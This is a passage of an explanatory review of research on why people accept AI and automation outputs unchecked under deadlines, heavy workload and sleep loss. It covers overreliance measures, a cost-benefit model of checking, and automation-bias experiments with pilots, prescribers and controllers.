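# Time pressure and workload as drivers of unsafe delegation to AI assistants

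## What unsafe delegation means and how it is measured

AI assistants answer questions, draft documents and recommend decisions for people who remain responsible for the result. These people can check an answer or accept it unchecked, but checking takes time and attention that they may not have when they are busy. Experiments in aviation, medicine and computing have tested whether people check less under pressure, and whether more errors get through when they do. The results conflict, partly because researchers often mean different things by "pressure" or "reliance".

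In an invented case, a hospital pharmacist has eleven discharge prescriptions to clear in the last half hour of a shift. The pharmacist asks an AI assistant whether a new antibiotic on one of them is safe to take with the patient's heart medicine. The assistant incorrectly answers yes. The hospital's drug reference lists a dangerous interaction, and looking it up would take two minutes. The pharmacist approves the prescription without checking the reference and opens the next one.

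### Delegation, reliance and error

Asking the assistant was delegation, which means letting an AI system do part of a task or judgement for which a person stays responsible. Approving the prescription based on the answer was reliance, which means acting on a system's output, whether it is right or wrong. The approval was also overreliance, because the output was wrong and the pharmacist could have found the error.

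In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. Someone in a hurry may distrust a system and still act on its answer because doing so saves time or reduces their workload. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak predictor of what people do when they are busy.

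Unsafe delegation means accepting an output unchecked when the expected harm to everyone affected outweighs the time and effort of checking. This definition applies at the moment of acceptance, before anyone knows whether the output is right. If the assistant's answer had happened to be correct, the pharmacist would not have overrelied, but the delegation would have been just as unsafe, because it saved two minutes at a real risk of hurting a patient. Conversely, a writer who accepts a poor synonym without opening a dictionary has overrelied but has not delegated unsafely, because a poor synonym does little harm.

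Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong automated advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both in one experiment. They had 120 medical students prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system, and each patient's list contained one medicine that the patient should not have had. For some patients, the system gave a correct alert. For others, it gave no alerts, and the students knew that it was not checking. For the rest, it gave no alert about the harmful medicine and a false alert about a safe one. Students who prescribed the harmful medicine made an omission error, and those who withheld the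 safe one because of the false alert made a commission error. All the students were told to double-check against a drug reference in the system.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than its failures warrant, as when an operator stops checking a gauge that has been right all week. It overlaps with automation bias because a person can miss a fault either by not looking or by assuming that no alarm means no fault. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. That claim does not cover how a short deadline would affect someone with a single task.

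### Time pressure, workload, fatigue and stakes

The pharmacist was under several pressures at once, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect. Time pressure means having less time than the task would take at the person's normal pace. Workload is the demand that all of a person's current tasks make on attention and effort. A person answering one question against a ten-second countdown is under high time pressure but has a low workload, while a controller watching four screens with no deadline has a high workload but little time pressure. Fatigue is reduced capacity after long work or lack of sleep, and it persists after the workload and time pressure end.

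High stakes differ from time pressure and workload because they make errors more serious without taking away time or attention, so they may well make people check more. Ibrahim and colleagues place stakes among the payoffs that a person weighs, and time and mental capacity among the limits on how much a person can process. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes evidence that people overrely less when a correct answer is worth more to them. One of its examples contrasts avoiding an unprofessional email to a boss with judging the sentiment of a tweet. Emergency rooms combine high stakes with short deadlines. If the two have opposite effects on checking, a study of emergency doctors that does not separate them could find more checking, less checking or no change.

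Ordinary work combines time pressure and workload. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a countdown in their pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, but concede that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the volume of cases, which is also workload. Lyell and colleagues studied workload by varying interruptions and the amount of information in each case, and neither had a detectable effect on automation bias. That result is some evidence about busy prescribers, but weaker evidence about prescribers who are short of time.

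### More reliance and worse reliance

Suppose that people accept 60% of an assistant's answers when they have time and 75% when they are rushed. The rushed group is better off if the extra answers it accepts are mostly correct, so a higher acceptance rate alone does not establish harm.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment with no deadline, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI model that was right on 75% of trials by design. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with written explanations. The share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% with the plainest display to 77.4% with the fullest, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Accuracy still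 rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. With the fullest display, participants were more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

The verdict depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In every hundred decisions, 75 came with correct advice, and people followed about 7.2 more of these. The other 25 came with wrong advice, and people followed about 2.1 more of those. The net gain is about 5.1 correct decisions per hundred. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable AI, the gain would shrink, becoming a loss once the AI was right less than about 47% of the time. Even at the original reliability, there would be a net loss if following a wrong answer did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is more plausible for decisions about medicines than about used cars.

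So a study has to report separately what people do when the advice is wrong. These cases have the least data, because a realistic assistant is right most of the time. In the car experiment, the differences among the four displays were statistically clear when the advice was correct but not when it was wrong.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate how much people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and always picks the answer more likely to be right, and the best score anyone could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

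In an invented example, the ideal score is 90, the best possible score at the person's own rate of reliance is 88, and the person actually scores 78. Two points of the shortfall come from following the AI too often or too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other ten come from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They then divide both figures by the gap between the ideal score and the score of the AI or the person alone, whichever is better. A deadline could worsen the choice of cases without changing the rate of reliance, and anyone who looked only at acceptance rates would miss the effect.

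Guo and colleagues also object that a simple count of right and wrong answers treats every accepted error as the same kind of overreliance. Accepting a wrong answer from the AI is a serious mistake if the person was clearly more likely to be right, but a minor one if the two were about equally likely to be right.

### The rate of following wrong advice

The most direct measure is the share of wrong recommendations that people act on. Researchers usually have to plant the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, some deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

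Such a figure needs a baseline, because people also make mistakes without help. In the prescribing experiment, students missed the harmful medicine in 77.8% of scenarios when the faulty system failed to flag it, and in 49.1% of scenarios with no alerts. The faulty system therefore accounts for about 29 percentage points, and the difficulty of the task for the rest. False alarms had a larger effect, raising the share of scenarios in which students withheld the safe medicine from 7.4% with no alerts to 64.3%.

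Even with a baseline, the rate cannot show whether a particular person was swayed by the advice or would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers usually address this by collecting an answer before showing the advice. In a yes-or-no task, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations, all listed by Raees and Papangelis. The final answer agrees with the advice in four of them. A simple agreement rate counts all four alike, even though the person changed their answer in only two, once from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

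### Negative consultations

A negative consultation occurs when a person switches from a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. It is the clearest sign that the advice caused the error. Published rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no judgements, including six negative consultations. The first answer was right in 70 judgements, and the advice was wrong in 15 of those. In ten other judgements, the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The rate of negative consultations is then 6% of all judgements, about 9% of those with a correct first answer, 24% of the 25 in which the advice contradicted the first answer, or 40% of the 15 in which wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer.

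| Six negative consultations as a share of | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all judgements with AI help | 100 | 6% |
| judgements with a correct first answer | 70 | 8.6% |
| judgements where first answer and advice differed | 25 | 24% |
| judgements with a correct first answer and wrong advice | 15 | 40% |

All four totals appear in the literature. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all judgements made with AI help, so their 38 negative consultations in 560 judgements give a rate of about 7%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which teams answered questions with AI help, reports a rate of 1.7% of the cases where the team was right at first. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides by initial disagreements. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the narrowest group, the only cases in which a negative consultation could have happened, and splits it into "over-reliance" and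 "correct self-reliance". Because the 7% and 1.7% rates use different totals, comparing them does not show which participants were easier to mislead.

The count also leaves out cases in which the person was already wrong and the advice confirmed the mistake, although a rushed person may miss a chance to catch an error this way. When the answer is a number, researchers also have to decide what counts as correct. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumour cells. If the true value is just under 25%, a change from 24% to 26% is therefore a negative consultation, but a change from 60% to 95% when the true value is 60% is not, because both answers are above the threshold.

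### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 20, the advice is 60 and the final estimate is 45, the person has moved 25 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight is 25/40 = 0.625. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

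The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, the weight can be erratic. For example, a first estimate of 58, advice of 60 and a final estimate of 63 give a weight of 2.5. The weight is negative when the person moves away from the advice. With a first estimate of 20, advice of 60 and a final estimate of 10, it is −0.25. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1. Others, including Rosbach and colleagues, use a version that always stays in that range. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. This version ignores the direction of the move, so the person who went from 20 to 10 gets 10/(10 + 50), or about 0.17, and appears to have followed the advice a little.

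The weight also doesn't measure whether the advice was right, which matters more for judging harm. In the first example, moving to 45 was a large improvement if the true value was 58, but if it was 22, the person started out nearly correct and ended far off. The weight is 0.625 in both cases. A high weight isn't necessarily a fault, either. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, when about 50% would generally have been rational for independent advice. A study that finds a higher weight under time pressure therefore also needs to report how far the final estimate was from the truth.

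### Checking, and the case of language models

Unsafe delegation involves accepting outputs without checking them, but none of these measures records whether anyone checked. Lyell and colleagues mention earlier studies in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, a pattern known as "looking but not seeing". More time to open the drug reference would help the invented pharmacist, but it might do little for someone who had read the entry without taking it in. To distinguish these two cases, an experimenter has to log what people open and read as well as what they answer.

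Unsafe delegation is harder to measure with language models. People often ask a chatbot a question before forming their own answer, so there is no initial answer to compare with their final one. The reply may be several paragraphs long, partly right, and revised over many turns, and a user may keep its argument but reject its conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the model's text users keep in their final version, planting errors in controlled studies, and tracking whether users click on sources or ask follow-up questions. The amount of text kept has the same weakness as an acceptance rate, since a user may keep a paragraph because it is correct. Planting errors and recording source clicks together come closer to capturing the pharmacist's situation, where the answer was wrong and the pharmacist did not open the reference.

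## How a deadline changes whether checking is worth it

Accepting an AI system's answer unchecked may be sensible, because checking takes minutes that could go to other work and most checks of a good assistant find nothing wrong. Dropping checks under a deadline is therefore careless only if those checks were worth making.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making when

p × d × L > t × v

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds an existing error, and L is the loss if the error gets through. The check takes t minutes, and v is the value of a minute in its best other use. The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is the value of the time the check takes.

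In an invented example, a self-employed customs broker asks an AI assistant for the tariff code of a shipment. The assistant gets 5% of codes wrong, and a wrong code causes $2,000 in fines and delays. Looking the code up in the official schedule takes ten minutes and catches 70% of wrong codes, so the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.7 × $2,000, or $70. On a quiet morning, when a minute of the broker's time is worth $1, the check costs $10 and the broker should do it. In the afternoon, other shipments are about to miss their vessel and a minute is worth $10. The check then costs $100, and the broker should skip it.

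A faster check may not help. If a three-minute skim of the schedule exposes a wrong code only 20% of the time, it is worth $20 and costs $30 that afternoon, so the broker should skip that too. A deadline makes each minute more expensive, and if it leaves too little time for a full check, it also lowers the chance of finding an error.

If the minute is really worth $10 to everyone affected, skipping the check in the afternoon is not unsafe delegation, because the clients whose goods would miss the vessel would lose more from the check than it would save. Relying on AI under pressure can therefore be rational, and an experiment that finds less checking under a deadline does not by itself show that people are making a mistake.

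Whether a check is worth doing also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a wrong code costs the broker only $500 and the client pays the rest. The check is then worth $17.50 to the broker. At $2 a minute it costs $20, so the broker skips it, although it is worth $70 to the broker and client together. This is unsafe delegation, even though the broker has made no error of reasoning. The value of a minute can also differ between the worker and everyone else. A worker whose manager punishes lateness may treat a minute as worth $10 when the delay would cost everyone else almost nothing.

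*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or accept the system's result unchecked. The employer has more at stake in the outcome than the worker does. Some workers in the model accept unchecked work to the employer's detriment, even though they know exactly how accurate the system is. Huang and colleagues call this "rational over-delegation".

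They then limit the worker's time. In their numerical example, workers get 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. Some workers would rather do the task themselves but don't have time. These workers are also poor at spotting the AI's errors, so checking gains them little, and they accept its answers unchecked even though it is less accurate than they are. A deadline can therefore make people use an assistant they would otherwise avoid, as well as check it less.

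*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical paper, models people who receive AI advice before deciding how much information to gather themselves. Even when they rationally choose the best balance between accuracy and effort, they may gather so much less information that their final decisions get worse.

### Predictions about checking

Rearranging the inequality gives a break-even error rate, t × v / (d × L), below which checking isn't worth it. For the broker's ten-minute check, this rate is about 0.7% in the morning and 7% in the afternoon. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, its work is worth checking only in the morning, and if it is wrong 0.5% of the time, checking isn't worth it at either time. So deadlines should reduce checking, and rarer errors should reduce it further. Research on monitoring automation similarly compares how often operators look at a gauge with how often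 an ideal operator would.

Making checks quicker should make them worth doing again. If the assistant linked to the exact line of the tariff schedule so that the broker could do the same check in one minute, the check would cost $10 in the afternoon and still be worth $70. But what the assistant adds has to make errors easier to find. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on companies' chatbots, sources make an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

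People can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search with diminishing returns, in which the chance of finding an error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The constant κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, and an error takes ten minutes to fix if the worker finds it and 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is then worth the time only if the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that rate, a worker who checks for the ideal length of time lets through errors in about 0.85% of outputs, because the worker checks less as the AI improves. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate until its error rate falls below the break-even rate and checking is no longer worth the time.

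That exact cancellation depends on the formula used for the search, as Lijo shows by trying others. The formula can still illustrate how a deadline might affect checking. Suppose time pressure makes each of the worker's minutes worth four ordinary ones, while an error that gets through still does as much harm as losing 600 ordinary minutes. The break-even rate rises to about 3.6%. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the ideal check shrinks from about twelve minutes to five, and about four times as many errors get through. With an AI that is wrong 3% of the time, the ideal check shrinks from about six minutes to nothing.

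### Misjudging the odds

All this assumes that people know roughly how often the assistant is wrong. That is hard to judge with strong models, because they can fail at things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so these are not everyday error rates. But the results show that errors persist in the strongest models, and that a right answer to one question is weak evidence about the next, even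 when the two are nearly the same.

Skipping checks also makes the error rate harder to learn. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who find out whether an answer is right only when they verify it, and who form too favourable an impression of the AI when they use it unchecked. If real users learn this way, a month of rushed work could leave someone too confident in an assistant even after the deadlines ease. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks a fairly unreliable AI is ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes per task at first but loses about 33 overall because of the extra errors. A worker who underestimates its accuracy by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. A person unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards checking.

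People can also misjudge how much time AI will save. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked some of their 1,237 participants to predict how long simple tasks would take and the others to do them. The first group expected AI help to save about 68 seconds per task. In the second group, people with and without AI help took about equally long overall, although those with help reported less effort. Someone short of time may therefore delegate a task they could have finished just as quickly alone. It is also hard to predict how long a check will take. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in Wilkins's *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (2026), points out that workers do not know whether an error exists or where it might be, so it is unclear when they should stop looking.

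### Experiments on costs and benefits

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known experimental case for treating overreliance as a choice. Earlier experiments had found that people followed wrong AI answers just as often when the answers came with explanations, and many researchers blamed mental shortcuts or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had been too much work to check. They ran five studies in which a total of 731 online participants picked which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

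Without explanations, people followed wrong AI suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Drawing the AI's route on the maze made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, where tracing a path by eye was manageable, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes. A wrong route passed through a wall in the drawing, so participants could catch the mistake without solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow than the drawing, and people overrelied on the AI more when they got them. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the wrong suggestions, but only 15 people saw that version.

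The researchers also varied the reward for a correct answer, and the 114 participants followed wrong suggestions less often when it was $0.50 than when it was $0.01. In the last study, participants could choose mazes with only a suggestion for full pay, or mazes with an explanation for less. They gave up more pay for explanations in harder mazes, and more for a drawn route than for a written one.

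These results fit the inequality well because people checked more when checking was easier or being right was worth more. They are weaker evidence about deadlines because none of the studies varied the time available. The stakes were also small, and a wall across a path is unusually clear proof of an error.

A newer experiment by Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Some heard that the disease was mild and that they could earn a bonus of £1.50, while others heard that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, with a stricter accuracy target. The high-stakes group took longer over its decisions but was no more accurate, and it followed wrong advice more often. People who took longer were more likely to keep a correct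 first answer when the AI's advice was wrong, but only in the low-stakes group.

Johnson suggests that participants found it hard to confirm their own judgements and deferred to the AI under pressure. In terms of the inequality, higher stakes raised L, but the extra minutes barely raised d. A maze can be solved with enough effort, whereas someone unsure what a symptom looks like may study the picture for longer without learning anything. The sample was small, and the bonus depended on the whole session rather than on each decision, so the result gives reason to doubt that higher stakes always help but doesn't prove that they backfire.

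### Whether hurried people weigh anything up

A more basic objection is that people in a hurry do not weigh whether checking is worth it. Dual-process theories in psychology distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. On this account, a person thinking fast accepts a plausible answer and never considers checking it. The experiments on "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny, grew out of these theories.

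The cost-benefit account can hold even when people don't consciously calculate whether to check an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the weighing as subconscious, and a habit of not checking answers that seem low-stakes could reflect sensible choices made earlier. But the account holds only if people change their behaviour when the costs and benefits change, and someone who never thinks of checking may not do so.

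Interviews with 12 regular AI users in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) give some support to each side. Participants described checking important work more closely and easing off once a tool had proved reliable, as the inequality predicts. One said that when rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." But another said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." In a follow-up experiment, 36 people supervising a coding agent often missed errors that the automated tests did not catch, while feeling confident, but readily noticed faulty code when a test visibly failed. That fits both accounts, since a failed test draws attention and makes an error nearly certain.

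The remedy depends on why people skip checks. People who weigh whether checking is worth it would check more if it were quicker, while people who never think of checking would first need a reminder. Both explanations predict less checking under a deadline, so a drop in checking alone doesn't show which one is right.

A plain reminder to check could show whether rushed people skip a check because they judged it not worth making or because they didn't think of it. The reminder changes none of the five quantities that determine whether checking is worthwhile, so it should only affect people who hadn't thought of checking. Researchers would have to tell participants that the reminders appear at random, or participants might take one as a sign that the answer is wrong. Another test is to make the check very quick. Counting the mugs in the picture takes a few seconds, so a person weighing the time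 against the benefit should do it even under a deadline.

The pattern of skipped checks could also show whether people under a deadline still consider which checks are worth the time. If an experimenter varied the stakes from item to item and logged what people opened, those who do should keep the checks that prevent the most harm per minute and drop the others, while people who had stopped considering checks would drop both kinds equally. Lijo proposes varying the stakes or telling participants the true error rate, to separate people who trust an AI too much from those who have good reason to check little. When Lijo told an AI reviewer the true error rate, it checked almost nothing at low rates and switched to checking nearly everything close to the break-even point. Human reviewers facing a deadline might not switch so sharply, and neither the maze studies nor Johnson's experiment imposed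 a deadline.

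## Competing tasks and lack of sleep: experiments on monitoring automation

Pilots and air traffic controllers often watch an automated system while doing other work by hand. They can look closely at only one display at a time, so each look at the automation takes a second or two away from other work. A pilot who studies the engine gauges for too long will soon see the plane drift off course, but ignoring the gauges does no harm unless an engine develops a fault and the automation misses it. Competing tasks can therefore discourage checking in the same way a deadline does, by making each second more valuable.

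### One task or three

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how people monitor automation in two experiments with 40 people. In the main one, participants ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the plane on target by hand and managed its fuel. Automation did the third task, detecting system malfunctions, but it missed some, and the participants had to catch those. The share of malfunctions the automation caught stayed either low or high for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

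Participants using automation of constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those using automation of varying reliability detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Average reliability probably doesn't explain it, because the varying automation alternated between the same two reliability levels that the constant groups had. More plausibly, people who see reliability rise and fall are reminded that the automation can fail, while those who see steady reliability get no new reason to check it.

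In the other experiment, participants only had to monitor the system, and they caught nearly every failure, whether the automation was constant or varying. The failures were therefore easy to see for anyone free to look, and the misses in the main experiment came from how people divided their attention.

Participants in these sessions encountered many automation failures, whereas a working pilot may go years without one. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) included only one failure per person. About half of the participants who had several tasks caught it. This design gives a rough estimate, but it is closer to the conditions in which people use reliable automation.

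An earlier experiment had found almost no harm. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. For half of the students, a computer aid announced conflicts, meaning two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. The aid missed two conflicts, one in the first half hour and one near the end. Each group of 20 students therefore had 40 chances in total to catch these two conflicts. The group with the aid caught 35, and the group without it caught 36.

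Students who had the aid were slower at first, taking an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the first missed conflict, against 14.1 seconds for the others. By the second, there was no clear difference, with averages of 26.0 and 23.9 seconds. Thackray and Touchstone had expected students to depend more on the aid as the session went on. They suggest that the students took their role as a backup seriously because the instructions had stressed it. Catching the first failure may also have made them more watchful.

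This result is compatible with the later ones because the students had only the radar screen to watch. With 40 chances to detect a failure in each group, a drop of ten percentage points in the detection rate could have been missed, but hardly a drop from detecting nearly all failures to detecting a third of them.

The kind of competing task may also matter. Keeping a simulated plane on target takes attention every few seconds throughout the session, whereas an interruption ends and the person can then return to the first task. That may be why interruptions had no detectable effect on automation bias in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues.

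### Missed events and false warnings in the cockpit

Automation can also mislead people by reporting something false. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid, and half had flight instruments alone. The students with the aid responded far less often than those who relied on their instruments, so the aid accounts for the extra errors.

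Professional pilots make these errors too. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published an experiment with pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In simulated flights, the pilots could make both omission and commission errors. When they described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. For instance, a pilot who had acted on a false warning might recall a second instrument confirming it. Recording what people look at is therefore much more reliable than asking them whether they checked.

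Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect, although pilots who would bear more of the loss from an error should have more reason to check. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and it may just mean that careful people both feel accountable and check.

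By contrast, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that students made fewer errors if they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Added accountability may help pilots less because they are already accountable for the lives of everyone on board.

### An explanation based on attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey propose a single model for complacency and automation bias. In this model, how much attention a person gives to an automated system depends on the person's disposition, the situation (including other tasks), and the properties of the automation, such as how consistently it works. When other tasks are demanding and the automation seems dependable, the person shifts attention away from it. They then look at fewer sources of information, or look at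 them without taking them in. If the automation fails while they are doing this, they may make an omission or commission error.

Automation usually does not fail, so a person who monitors it less gets more work done and suffers no harm, which encourages them to monitor it even less. Noticing a failure draws their attention back to the automation. This feedback could explain why people monitored varying automation so much better than constant automation. It also fits the finding of Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, that people monitor better when a system adjusts how it shares tasks with them.

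Evidence for the individual steps comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), in which engineering students worked with a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. When a part such as an oxygen valve failed, an alarm came on and an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Students could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, each of which took a mouse click to open and stayed visible for ten seconds. The program recorded every click, so the researchers knew which readings each student had checked.

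They concluded that people can follow a wrong diagnosis for three reasons. Some do not open all the readings they need. Others open them, see that they contradict the aid, and decide to believe the aid anyway. Others open them but do not notice the contradiction. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not opened all the readings they needed.

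According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice does not eliminate the problem. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and teams are prone to it too. Seeing an aid fail seems to help more than being warned that it can. Manzey and colleagues report that people checked less if they had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, and that one failure affected behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses.

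The model is better at explaining results than at predicting them. It does not specify how many extra tasks a person can take on before monitoring suffers, or how much it will suffer. It also does not clearly predict the effect of fatigue, since tired people might check the automation less to save effort, or more because they don't trust themselves.

### How much monitoring is enough

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the idea of complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in safety investigations, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent means blaming the operator "for failure to detect signals". Moray and Inagaki argue that a missed failure does not prove that the operator monitored too little. To prove that, a researcher has to know how often an ideal operator would have looked.

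Suppose a fault stays visible on a gauge for ten seconds. An operator who glances at the gauge every 30 seconds will catch a third of such faults, and one who glances every 12 seconds will catch five in six. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how often faults occur, how much harm they do, and how much each glance takes away from other tasks. If looking every 30 seconds is the best use of the operator's attention, the operator has done nothing wrong by missing two-thirds of the faults, and the responsibility lies with whoever gave one person so many things to watch.

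In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the ideal way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. They assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than people with other kinds, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

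In this model, the best monitoring strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This is surprising because each check is normally less valuable when errors are rarer. The best strategy evidently depends on which losses a model includes, so people can't settle the dispute by calculating an ideal monitoring rate unless they first agree on those losses.

One reply to Moray and Inagaki is to use tasks in which a sufficient check is clearly defined. In the life-support simulation, certain readings show whether a diagnosis is right. A student who approves a repair without opening them has checked too little to know, whatever the ideal rate of monitoring might be. This answers the objection only in part, because the readings set a standard for being certain, and a busy person may have good reason to accept less.

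The 1993 experiment supports another reply. The groups with constant and varying automation had the same other tasks, so the constant-automation group could evidently have caught more failures. Whether it should have depends on whether the extra monitoring would have worsened its flying or fuel management.

### A night without sleep

Researchers in Berlin used the life-support simulation to find out whether sleep-deprived people rely more on an automated aid. Thirty-two engineering students worked with the aid in two sessions a week apart, one between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. and the other between 4 a.m. and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. They knew that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and the researchers had told them to check its diagnoses. The aid was right every time until near the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. The second session was during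 the day for half of the students and at night for the other half.

| | Day | Night, after more than 20 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary readings that students opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The sleepless students checked more and made fewer commission errors. The last row is based on one decision per student, but the records of what they opened are consistent with it. By day, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5% of the readings needed to check it, while the nine who rejected it had opened them all. Those seven had also been checking less and less over the session.

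The students took extra care at night, but they were slower at the task they had alongside repairing faults, which was to confirm the radio link with the cabin by clicking on an icon whenever it appeared. Their responses slowed further as the session went on, and they rated the work as more of an effort. Half of the students had a more automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they approved the diagnosis. These students had more trouble at night than by day when they had to go back to working without it.

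The researchers had thought tired people might check less to save effort. They suggest instead that the students knew they were impaired and took more care to compensate, or kept busy to stay awake. They add that this may happen only when people have a fairly low workload and can spare the effort.

### Tired and overloaded controllers

An air traffic experiment suggests the opposite. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students manage a simulated sector of airspace for three half-hour sessions. The students accepted aircraft into the sector and handed them off as they left. Automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself for half of the students. For the others, it highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the students decided whether to act. Both versions failed on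 six of the 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve unaided.

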